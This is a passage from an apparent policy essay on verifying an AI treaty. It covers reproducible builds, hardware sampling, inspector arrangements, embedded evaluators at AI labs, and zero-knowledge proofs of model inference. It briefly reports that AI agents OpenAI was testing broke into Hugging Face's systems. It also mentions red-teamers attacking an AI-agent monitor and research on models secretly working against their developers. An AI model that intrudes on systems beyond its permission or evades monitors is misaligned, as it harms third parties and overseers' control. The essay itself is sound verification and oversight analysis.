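The builds still did not match, because Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own binaries. Engineers from both sides worked on four pilot products, and after considerable effort they could rebuild one. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks could not support.

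The HCSEC Oversight Board traced the problem to poor control of the build process. Huawei's build machines contained leftover code from earlier products, and some compilers gave different results from one run to the next. Components with the same version number could also differ significantly, so an inspector who read one copy could not assume the others were the same.

By the end of 2019, about eight years after the first attempt, HCSEC could match eight product builds. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei had achieved it through a special project for Britain rather than its normal way of making software. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei promised matching builds for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

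Two states should find this easier if they require reproducible builds from the start, since their program would be much smaller than a mobile network's. They could also set a stricter standard than HCSEC, which accepted binaries that were equivalent but not identical as long as Huawei could explain the differences. A treaty should require identical files, because changing a single byte can switch off a check.

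Even if the two states' binaries match, a malicious compiler could have put the same back door into both. To guard against this, each state could compile the agreed compiler's source code with a different compiler that it trusts, then use the resulting compiler to build the agreed program. If the agreed compiler is honest and its output is reproducible, this produces exactly the same binary as before.

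### What attestation adds

The inspectors also have to confirm which binary is on the machine. If they ask the operator for a copy, the operator may give them the right file while the machine runs a different one. They can remove the storage and read it with their own equipment, or rely on attestation, in which the hardware signs a hash of the code it has loaded.

However, attestation can't show that the code is acceptable. If the program passed any model whose file contained a certain hidden number, the hardware would still sign a valid report, so the rival also needs a review of the source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board gave a similar warning about its own work, saying that matching source code to a binary provides no assurance about quality or security.

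### Why Britain got only limited assurance

In each of its reports from 2018 to 2020, the Board offered only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment in the long term. In 2018, this was partly because HCSEC could not match the source code it had reviewed to the binaries in British networks, and partly because long-term support for critical third-party software would end before the products using it reached end of life.

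Matching the eight builds did not restore full assurance, because HCSEC kept finding serious faults in the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei still broke its own rules for writing secure code, and that the NCSC had no confidence in Huawei's ability to fix the underlying problems. Limited assurance was possible only because HCSEC's work had given Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects.

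The NCSC regarded these discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working. This is reasonable, because without HCSEC, Britain would have known much less about the equipment it depended on. But HCSEC's record is evidence that inspectors can find careless mistakes, and little evidence about whether they would find a back door that a state had carefully hidden.

Britain was also in a weaker position than the two states would be, because Huawei's equipment was already in its networks and would take years to replace. If their inspectors found a program too complicated to judge, the two states could refuse to install it in the auditing environment.

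### Checking firmware, cables and ports

Firmware starts before the program and may be able to change it in memory, so even the right program can give wrong answers. The inspectors should check the firmware on every component, including network cards, disks and the small controllers that let administrators manage a server remotely. Without the firmware's source code, they can still confirm that all devices of the same type have the same version. This would expose a change to one device but not a back door in the version all the devices share. The inspectors should also read the firmware directly from its memory chips, because altered firmware could report a false hash.

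Next, they compare the wiring with an agreed diagram:

1. They trace each cable by hand and check that both ends are where the diagram shows them.
2. They remove or seal every network port that the diagram leaves unused.
3. They look for wireless parts and for cables that leave the room.
4. They photograph everything, so that later inspectors can spot changes.

Inspectors could do all this thoroughly in an auditing environment of three racks. A pass shows that the room had no visible connections that day other than those in the diagram. It does not show what is inside the devices or whether somebody adds a cable the next day, so the room also needs cameras and seals.

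The 200,000-GPU data centre is far too large to check in this much detail, but simpler checks can still be useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could count the chips immediately and install cameras to make sure none leave. It also suggests limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else, fast enough to answer customers' queries but too slow for the group to take part in a large training run. These checks would require physical access and continued monitoring, but inspectors would not have to read any code.

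This could work because sending answers takes much less bandwidth than training. In the earlier worst case of 2,000 tokens a second per GPU and 17 bits per token, a group of 128 GPUs would send about 4.4 million bits a second, so a link of 10 million bits a second would be enough for its answers. In training, the groups would have to exchange updates to the model's weights. With a trillion weights and two bytes per weight, one full set would take about 18 days to cross that link. But developers are finding ways to train with much less communication, so the two states would need to review the speed limit regularly.

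### What researchers ask inspectors to check

Harack and colleagues argue that reliable digital verification usually requires looking at the whole stack, from hardware to software. They recommend keeping the infrastructure open to both sides while the content of the tests stays secret. They also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. An inspector who visits a data centre on a military base may learn things unrelated to AI, which gives the host a good reason to refuse the visit.

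Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the network taps and the sensors that measure power use, and to restrict what these devices can do. They also call for tamper-proof enclosures around servers, and for small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure.

Some of the checks inspectors want are still research problems. Even after verifying a machine's system software, inspectors need a way to find out which program it is running and where its model and data are, even if the operator tries to disguise them. They also need a way to compare a scan of a finished chip with the code that describes its circuits. Without this, they can read a chip's design but will struggle to show that the chip follows it.

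### Opening devices at random

To find out what is inside the hardware, the inspectors have to open some of it. Suppose the operator owns 1,000 devices of the same type and has secretly altered ten. The inspectors draw 260 at random, so 740 stay closed. The first altered device escapes with a probability of 740/1,000. If it does, the next escapes with a probability of 739/999, and so on. The chance that all ten escape is

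740/1,000 × 739/999 × … × 731/991 ≈ 0.048.

The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one altered device. The formula for sampling customers' requests would give about 300 draws instead of 260, because it allows for drawing the same item twice.

The required sample depends heavily on how many devices the operator has altered:

| Altered devices among 1,000 | Devices to examine for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one |
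|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | about 780 |
| 5 | about 450 |
| 10 | about 260 |
| 100 | about 30 |

The calculation covers only the chance that an altered device reaches the laboratory, where staff still have to recognise the alteration. If they recognise each one only half the time, the chance of finding any of the ten falls from 95 to about 75 per cent. If they cannot recognise the alteration at all, as may happen when a saboteur changes only a chip's dopants, they would find none of the ten even if they opened all 1,000 devices.

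HCSEC also found hardware hard to check. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, the company began replacing American parts with ones from other suppliers. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected that the centre would need much more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence in the new products, which might limit how many products it could examine. In July 2020, the NCSC advised British operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that tighter American rules would prevent it from giving enough assurance about them.

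### What destructive testing costs the operator

A thorough examination destroys the device. If the 1,000 devices were GPUs that cost $30,000 each, examining a sample of 260 would destroy $7.8 million worth of GPUs, about a quarter of the operator's stock. The table shows the cost for the whole data centre at the same price per GPU.

| GPUs altered out of 200,000 | GPUs to destroy for a 95 per cent chance | Cost at $30,000 each |
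|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 300 | $9 million |
| 200 | about 3,000 | $90 million |
| 10 | about 52,000 | about $1.6 billion |

Destructive testing is a reasonable way to look for widespread tampering, but no operator would accept the cost of using it to find ten altered GPUs. If a few altered devices could do serious harm, the states should run the critical work on a few small devices, because they can afford to destroy many spares of those.

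Inspecting a sample of devices could also expose secrets, since a device that has held model weights cannot safely go to a foreign laboratory. The inspectors could take their sample before the devices process any confidential data, but this would miss later tampering. Alternatively, the two states could put the laboratory in the operator's building, with staff from both sides present, and destroy the remains of the sampled devices there.

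The states also need to agree on who pays. If the operator bears the whole cost, the rival could demand large samples just to harm the operator. If the rival has to pay for every device that turns out to be sound, it will choose its samples more carefully.

### Inspecting again after an update

An inspector's approval applies only to the version examined. In 2019, HCSEC found critical flaws in some of Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that could switch off other protections. An inspector who had approved the old version and trusted the fix would have missed that command.

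Several versions of the same product also multiply the work. In the same year, four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and HCSEC had to analyse each one separately. Two states should therefore allow only one version of the program in each cluster at any time.

Reproducible builds make later inspections quicker. If inspectors have already matched the old source code to the old binary, they can concentrate on the changed lines and the parts of the program those lines affect. They still have to rebuild the whole program and check that the result matches the new binary. A firmware update or a replacement network card needs its own check, even if the main program stays the same.

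Inspections can delay urgent repairs. If somebody discovers a dangerous flaw in the auditing environment, the states may not want to use the old program while their inspectors review the new one. They can pause verification for a few weeks, because each state can still challenge its rival's stored records once the new version passes inspection.

The operator could also slow down the inspection by supplying equipment late. In 2020, Huawei missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine hardware items that HCSEC had requested. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the delays had not harmed the centre's work. A rival state would be less forgiving, so the agreement should set a date after which the inspection counts as failed if any equipment is still missing.

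### Giving the inspectors less to read

Inspection is much more manageable when the device is small and does only one job. One person reading 100 lines a day could finish the 3,543 lines that describe the TrustGuard sentry in about seven weeks, but would need about 400 years for a system with ten million lines.

Some devices are so simple that inspectors can test every input. An output filter that receives 16-bit messages has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in moments. However, this test is conclusive only if the filter has no memory of earlier messages. If it can count messages, a saboteur could make it behave correctly 100,000 times and leak something on the next one.

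Formal verification can deal with cases like this by using a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit design follows its specification for every possible sequence of inputs. Engineers could prove that the filter never lets through anything except "pass" or "fail". The inspectors would then have to read the specification and trust the proof checker, but they would no longer need to search the design for a case that breaks the rule.

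A proof shows only that a filter follows its specification, and the filter will still let through a false "pass" if the specification allows one. A proof about source code applies to the binary only if the build is trustworthy. If the proof is about a circuit, the inspectors need evidence that the finished chip has the same circuit, which again raises the problem of comparing scans with designs.

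Baker and colleagues call for openly published and thoroughly vetted designs for the parts of an AI chip that control start-up and protect confidential data. Chipmakers would then have to build these designs into their leading products. The rest of the chip would still be far too complex for inspectors to check in the same way. A language model that judges what a customer meant would also be too complex to check this way, because nobody can write an exact specification of the right answer.

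## Choosing and controlling the inspecting institution

Even the most automated design for the 200,000-GPU data centre needs people to read the program, watch workers install the clusters and decide what an unexplained mismatch means. These people will learn things the agreement does not allow them to report, so the two states have to settle who employs them, who pays them and what happens if they disclose confidential information.

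### What people notice and what they remember

The states can wipe a computer's memory and restrict its output to "pass" or "fail", but an inspector who has read about a training method will remember it after leaving. A foreign agency can bribe or blackmail an inspector, and the inspector's own government can give them orders. Experts can read a program line by line to see what it will do, but they cannot examine a person that way. Although vetting may reveal debts or foreign contacts, an inspector who was honest when hired may not stay honest.

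People are better than programs at noticing what nobody thought to look for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In our data centre, an inspector might notice that a row of servers logged as idle is hot, and then ask three engineers about it separately.

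Such conversations need little preparation. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could be available sooner than new monitoring hardware. How well these two methods work depends on how many people know about a violation, and on whether those people stay loyal and can lie convincingly.

Inspectors cannot read everything, though. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated initially had only two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Treaty inspectors would probably have to rely on AI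 agents too. Those agents would read the operator's secrets, so they would have to run inside the auditing environment.

A larger inspection team makes a false pass less likely, which protects the rival, but makes a leak of the operator's confidential data more likely. Suppose each inspector has a 2 per cent chance of secretly working for the operator and a 2 per cent chance of secretly working for the rival, and any inspector can file a dissenting report. The operator must then control the whole team to get a false pass, while the rival needs only one member to get a leak.

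| Inspectors | Chance that all work for the operator | Chance that at least one works for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | about 4% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | about 6% |
| 6 | less than one in a billion | about 11% |

Adding a second inspector makes a false pass far less likely, but inspectors beyond the third mainly add to the risk of a leak. Two or three therefore seems a sensible number for the most sensitive records, even if dozens of others check cables and seals. The table assumes that each inspector's loyalty is independent of the others'. That assumption fails if a government can threaten several of its citizens at once, so the members of a small team should come from different countries.

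### Four possible employers

| Employer | Who appoints and pays | Access | What it may report | Who punishes a leak | How a side could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival state | The rival does both | What the treaty allows, usually under escort | The agreed finding, to its own government | Only the rival, which may have ordered the leak | The rival controls it from the start; the operator could bribe individuals |
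| An international body | Its head appoints, and member states pay | The same treaty rights at every site | A standard report to member states | The body itself, and sometimes a national court | Governments can press their own citizens on the staff or withhold money |
| A private auditor | Usually the audited company | What the contract allows | An opinion for the board, a regulator or the public | Courts, under the contract | The company can offer more business; a government can put pressure on the firm |
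| An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company | The company chooses; the company or donors pay | In principle, close to an employee's | Its own findings, often after redactions | The company, by ending access or suing | The evaluator may soften its findings to keep its access; a foreign agency can recruit its staff |

The rival would most trust its own inspectors, whom the operator would trust least. The United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, but mainly to count and identify large objects. The rival's staff could similarly count chips and check seals in our data centre, since neither task requires reading anything confidential.

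An international body is a better choice for the confidential part, because neither state commands all of its staff. But it would have trouble recruiting, since most people who know how companies train the leading models work for those companies, and many are citizens of one of the two states.

Private auditors have a conflict of interest when the audited company pays them, but the payment does not always decide the result. Huawei funded its British centre, and the centre's Oversight Board still gave only limited assurance, but a British official chaired that board. A commercial auditor whom the client can replace lacks that protection. Rival states face a further difficulty because every firm is based in some country whose government can pressure it.

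An embedded evaluator sees the most, including how the company reaches its decisions. This access is very useful at a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but it would be much less useful at a hostile site, because the evaluator depends on the host for nearly everything it sees.

The best arrangement for the two states is probably to have an international body handle anything confidential and each state's own inspectors do the physical checks. A national regulator could use private auditors if it chose them itself and paid them from a fee on the whole industry.

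### Rules from nuclear and chemical inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which applies the Chemical Weapons Convention, have decades of experience with hosts that do not trust their inspectors.

The IAEA and the OPCW both bind their staff to secrecy. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and to share confidential information only with staff who need it. Every OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW's Director-General can punish an employee who breaks the agreement and, in serious cases, lift the employee's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the organisation itself from liability, so a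 state cannot claim damages from it for such a leak.

A host state can also refuse inspectors by name. Under the IAEA's agreement, it may object at any time, and the agency then proposes someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to its Board of Governors. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 30 days to reject names on the list of inspectors. They may also object later, but a state cannot remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection. This keeps a state from delaying an inspection by rejecting one inspector after another.

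*Managed access* lets the host hide secrets unrelated to the inspection. When one state demands a challenge inspection of another under the Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, and log off its computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also let the inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of opening all of them. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

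OPCW inspectors then have ten days to write a factual report, which the organisation keeps confidential. They may include only facts relevant to compliance, and they must describe how well the host cooperated. Inspectors who disagree can attach their own observations.

Most of this would work in a data centre with small changes. The states could agree on the list of inspectors well before any inspection, and a note on cooperation would document problems such as late equipment. Free text is riskier, because an inspector could hide a message in the wording. The states should replace it with a form with fixed answers, including a box for "I disagree with this finding".

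Managed access is harder to copy in a data centre. A chemical plant can cover a control panel and still let inspectors take a sample from a tank, because the secret and the evidence are in different places. The file that shows which model ran also contains the weights, so covering it would hide the evidence too. The rule on samples is a better guide, since a test for listed chemicals gives a yes-or-no answer, much like an automated intermediary does.

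The Convention also bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from challenge inspection teams. If the two states were the United States and China, the same rule would exclude a large share of the world's qualified people.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, analysed 24 of the IAEA's tools. One proposal is that data centre operators file a confidential list of all their hardware, modelled on the lists of nuclear material states already submit. Krawec considers this hard to achieve soon because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's effectiveness to comparing states' reports with inspectors' findings and other sources, such as trade data and news reports. Such comparisons also make it harder to profit from a bribe, because a corrupt inspector's report has to agree with records the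 inspector does not control.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

An AI inspector can learn something far more valuable from a single remark than a nuclear inspector learns from the size of a plant's uranium stock. Knowing that a plant holds 12 tonnes of uranium would do little to help anyone build a bomb. But suppose an AI developer spends $100 million on 200 experiments and discovers that a change in the order of the training data makes its next model much cheaper to train. The inspector can remember the change without taking notes, and a rival that hears of it can skip most of the experiments.

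Guards who search inspectors for storage devices can stop them from taking a model's trillion weights, which nobody could memorise, but inspectors can still remember the methods they see. A five-year secrecy agreement would probably outlast the value of most such methods, since AI techniques change quickly. But a breach would be hard to prove, because a rival that adopts a method can say, perhaps truthfully, that its own researchers discovered it.

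The states could forbid inspectors from working for competitors for some years after their inspection work ends. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "cool off periods" among its protocols for outside assessors. But long bans would deter many of the people best qualified for the job, and an inspector can pass on a secret without changing employers.

To check that only approved models ran, the intermediary needs the traffic and the model files, but nobody needs to know how the developer trained the models. This is safer because the training methods can stay secret. An agreement about training would not have this advantage, because inspectors would have to judge the methods, among other things.

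### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Much of this was hypothetical for AI until September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic began with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

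METR followed in October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

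These terms settle access and disclosure much more firmly than those of most earlier reviews. They still would not allow METR to run the check in our example, because that check depends on customers' traffic.

Other evaluators get less than METR. Anthropic plans three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Those in the lowest tier receive less information and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

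Evaluators' independence from the companies they assess is less settled. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

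UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

METR's earlier work includes a practice worth copying. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full text and judged the redactions, including whether it agreed with the published reasons for them. This gave readers an outside opinion on whether Anthropic had good grounds to withhold the passages they could not see. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, even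 though that section relied heavily on unpublished evidence.

### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its agreement in unusual detail. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December to examine how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing and equipment.

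OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about the internal-only models. In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

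Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, a team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. The agreement also covers what the team remembers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rule that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

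This rule limits disclosure without requiring an assessor to forget a conversation. It also gives OpenAI a good deal of control, particularly because the company decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, if other employees approach Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

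Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise to give them access like that of an employee. He thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract to help OpenAI, since its findings are mainly for the company's own researchers. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI's control over the assessments more harshly, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The main criticism is fair on the published terms, which fix each assessor's access only for a narrow task and let OpenAI refuse to widen it.

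Employees also need to feel safe when they talk to outsiders. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, a treaty would need to specify which subjects employees may discuss with inspectors and forbid the operator from punishing them for doing so. That ban would be hard to enforce against a government that controlled both the operator and the courts.

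### The White House accord and state law

Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The auditor is to assess whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

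The clause does not define independence, specify what the auditor may see, or require anyone to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the clause with arrangements ranging from METR's role at Anthropic to a short review by a firm that depends on the company's business. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal, according to the headline of *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Schellman sells AI assurance services, so it would gain from stricter rules.

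OpenAI presents its pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards, and acknowledged in the text that governments may later turn the commitments into law. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register in which AI auditors would have to enrol. A register can help exclude auditors with a record of misconduct, but enrolment alone does not give an auditor the right to enter a data centre.

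### Letting machines read the secrets

The two states can avoid part of the problem by showing inspectors as little confidential data as possible. Inspectors would review the program, test it on invented data and watch both sides seal the auditing environment. They would leave before the operator loaded any real records. The machines would then examine the traffic and the weights, and the inspectors would see only the permitted answers. They would return on a fixed schedule, and whenever an alarm was upheld on appeal, to check the seals and decide whether the program needed retesting.

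Having machines read the records also reduces the number of inspectors needed. If the environment checks 1,000 records a day and a person needs ten minutes to read each one, human review would take about 21 inspectors working eight hours a day, and all of them would see customers' documents. If the machines raise one false alarm a day, one or two people can deal with it.

Inspectors who never see raw data will notice less. The states could allow two or three members of the international body to examine a few records inside the sealed room and send out only a fixed form. If they saw something suspicious that the program did not cover, they could ask for a new test, which both states would have to sign before it ran.

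Conversations with staff can guide the machines' checks in the same way. Suppose the operator runs an unapproved model on 400 of its 200,000 GPUs, and each GPU handles the same amount of traffic. Ten random challenges across the whole site have only about a 2 per cent chance of catching it. But suppose an engineer tells an inspector that one group of 1,000 GPUs is behaving oddly, and that group contains all 400. If the taps record each group's traffic separately, ten random challenges within that group have a better than 99 per cent chance of catching it.

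The inspector would not have to report the conversation, because the failed check would be enough evidence. But if the inspectors aimed a burst of challenges at one group, the operator would realize that somebody had talked. The inspectors should therefore spread the ten challenges over several weeks and mix them with random ones, even though this gives the operator more time to run the model.

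## Replacing the intermediary with cryptographic proofs

Inspectors, secure processors and clusters all have to read the operator's secrets, so the two states must agree on who builds, employs and guards them. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by having the operator's own computers examine the confidential data and produce a file. The rival can use the file to check the result without trusting those computers or seeing the data. Cankaya treats such proofs as a "plan B" that would replace the air-gapped clusters if the technology matures.

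### One statement about one request

For a challenged request, the operator would prove that the committed model, given the committed input, produced the committed output. The rival already holds the tap's hashes of the traffic and a commitment to each approved model. If the proof passes, the rival learns that an approved model turned the recorded question into the recorded answer, without seeing the weights, the question or the answer.

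*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties that such a proof needs. *Completeness* means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. *Soundness* means a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement, so the rival can trust the answer. *Zero knowledge* means the verifier learns only that the statement is true, so the operator's data stays secret.

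The operator makes the proof roughly as follows:

1. It runs the model in whole-number arithmetic and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It commits to these results and to the weights.
3. A random challenge, which the operator could not predict when it committed, combines billions of equations between these numbers into a few.
4. The operator shows that the few equations hold, using random masks to hide the numbers themselves.

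A simpler check on matrices shows why a random challenge works. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Computing A × B in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a column r of random numbers and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes 300 million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use related methods that work on committed numbers the checker never sees.

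To save time, provers calculate with remainders after division by a prime number. With the prime 7, 3 + 5 leaves a remainder of 1, so a dishonest prover could claim that the sum was 1 and pass the check. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2 billion and proves limits on every number in the calculation so that none can wrap around in this way.

### When both sides have secrets

The operator can prove how its model answered a customer because it knows the weights, the question and the answer, but it would have to read the rival's hidden test questions to do the same for them. *Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) lets the two sides run the test without showing each other their private inputs. Their computers exchange scrambled pieces of the data and reveal only the agreed result.

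Suppose the operator's secret number is 20 and the rival's is 30. The operator splits 20 into 73 and −53 and gives the rival 73. The rival splits 30 into 12 and 18 and gives the operator 12. The operator adds −53 and 12 to get −41, while the rival adds 73 and 18 to get 91. These results add up to 50, the correct sum, and neither side has seen the other's number. Real systems draw the pieces at random from a fixed range, so that one piece alone reveals nothing. Multiplication requires further messages between the two sides, and a language model does billions of multiplications for each token.

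MPC alone does not show that the operator entered the approved model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that takes little computation, but in a different setting, where the weights are public and the customer's question is private. The customer inserts a few extra tokens, for example three, at random positions in the scrambled question. The customer knows how the real model scores these tokens, and the provider cannot tell which ones they are.

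On models with up to 8 billion weights, honest runs differed by at most 11 on the method's distance measure, while a single step of extra training moved the scores by at least 471. The method can therefore detect a lightly retrained model, which the main DiFR experiments did not test. On a model with 7 billion weights, a variant of the method was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method in the comparison. A provider that skips one token of a 100-token question still passes about 97 per cent of the time, though it saves very little work.

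In our example, someone with access to the secret weights would first have to calculate the known scores. MPC would also send scrambled pieces of the weights to the rival's computers, whereas Cankaya wants no confidential data to leave the site, even encrypted. MPC is therefore worth considering for the two states mainly for hidden tests, while zero-knowledge proofs suit the routine check of approved models.

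### From zkLLM to FlashProve

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 GPUs could make about 10,800 proofs a day. If the rival chose which requests to check at random and every proof passed, it could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.028 per cent of requests were violations. At 17 billion requests a day, there could still be almost 5 million violations.

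zkLLM's proofs were small. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a proof for a 7-billion-weight model took 388 seconds to make, but was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check. The paper's own method is much faster because it opens only one sampled path through the model. But it hands over the weights and internal values on that path, so an operator with secret weights could not use it.

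In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU. Proofs for much larger models became practical in 2026. That November, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and outside researchers released a prototype called FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

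According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. Anthropic says an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Sable, which Solberg also released in November, covers longer texts, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. At 3,000 proofs a day, the rival would collect that many within a week. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a third system, which proves samples of ordinary floating-point computation, so far mostly on small models.

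| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | One GPU | 803 seconds | 183 kB for a 7-billion-weight model | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
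| FlashProve-Next, 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B | One RTX 6000D | 450 seconds, samples only | About 8 MB | Intended, but part of the security argument is unfinished |

At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about eight hours to generate 3,000 proofs of 1,024 tokens each. A hundred H100s could generate about 930,000 a day, enough to rule out a violation rate above 0.00032 per cent, or about 55,000 forbidden requests a day. Checking that many proofs would occupy about 225 CPU cores, since each proof takes one core about 21 seconds.

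Proving all the traffic is not yet feasible. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a fast commercial-style installation needs to read the same text.

### Extrapolating to the largest models

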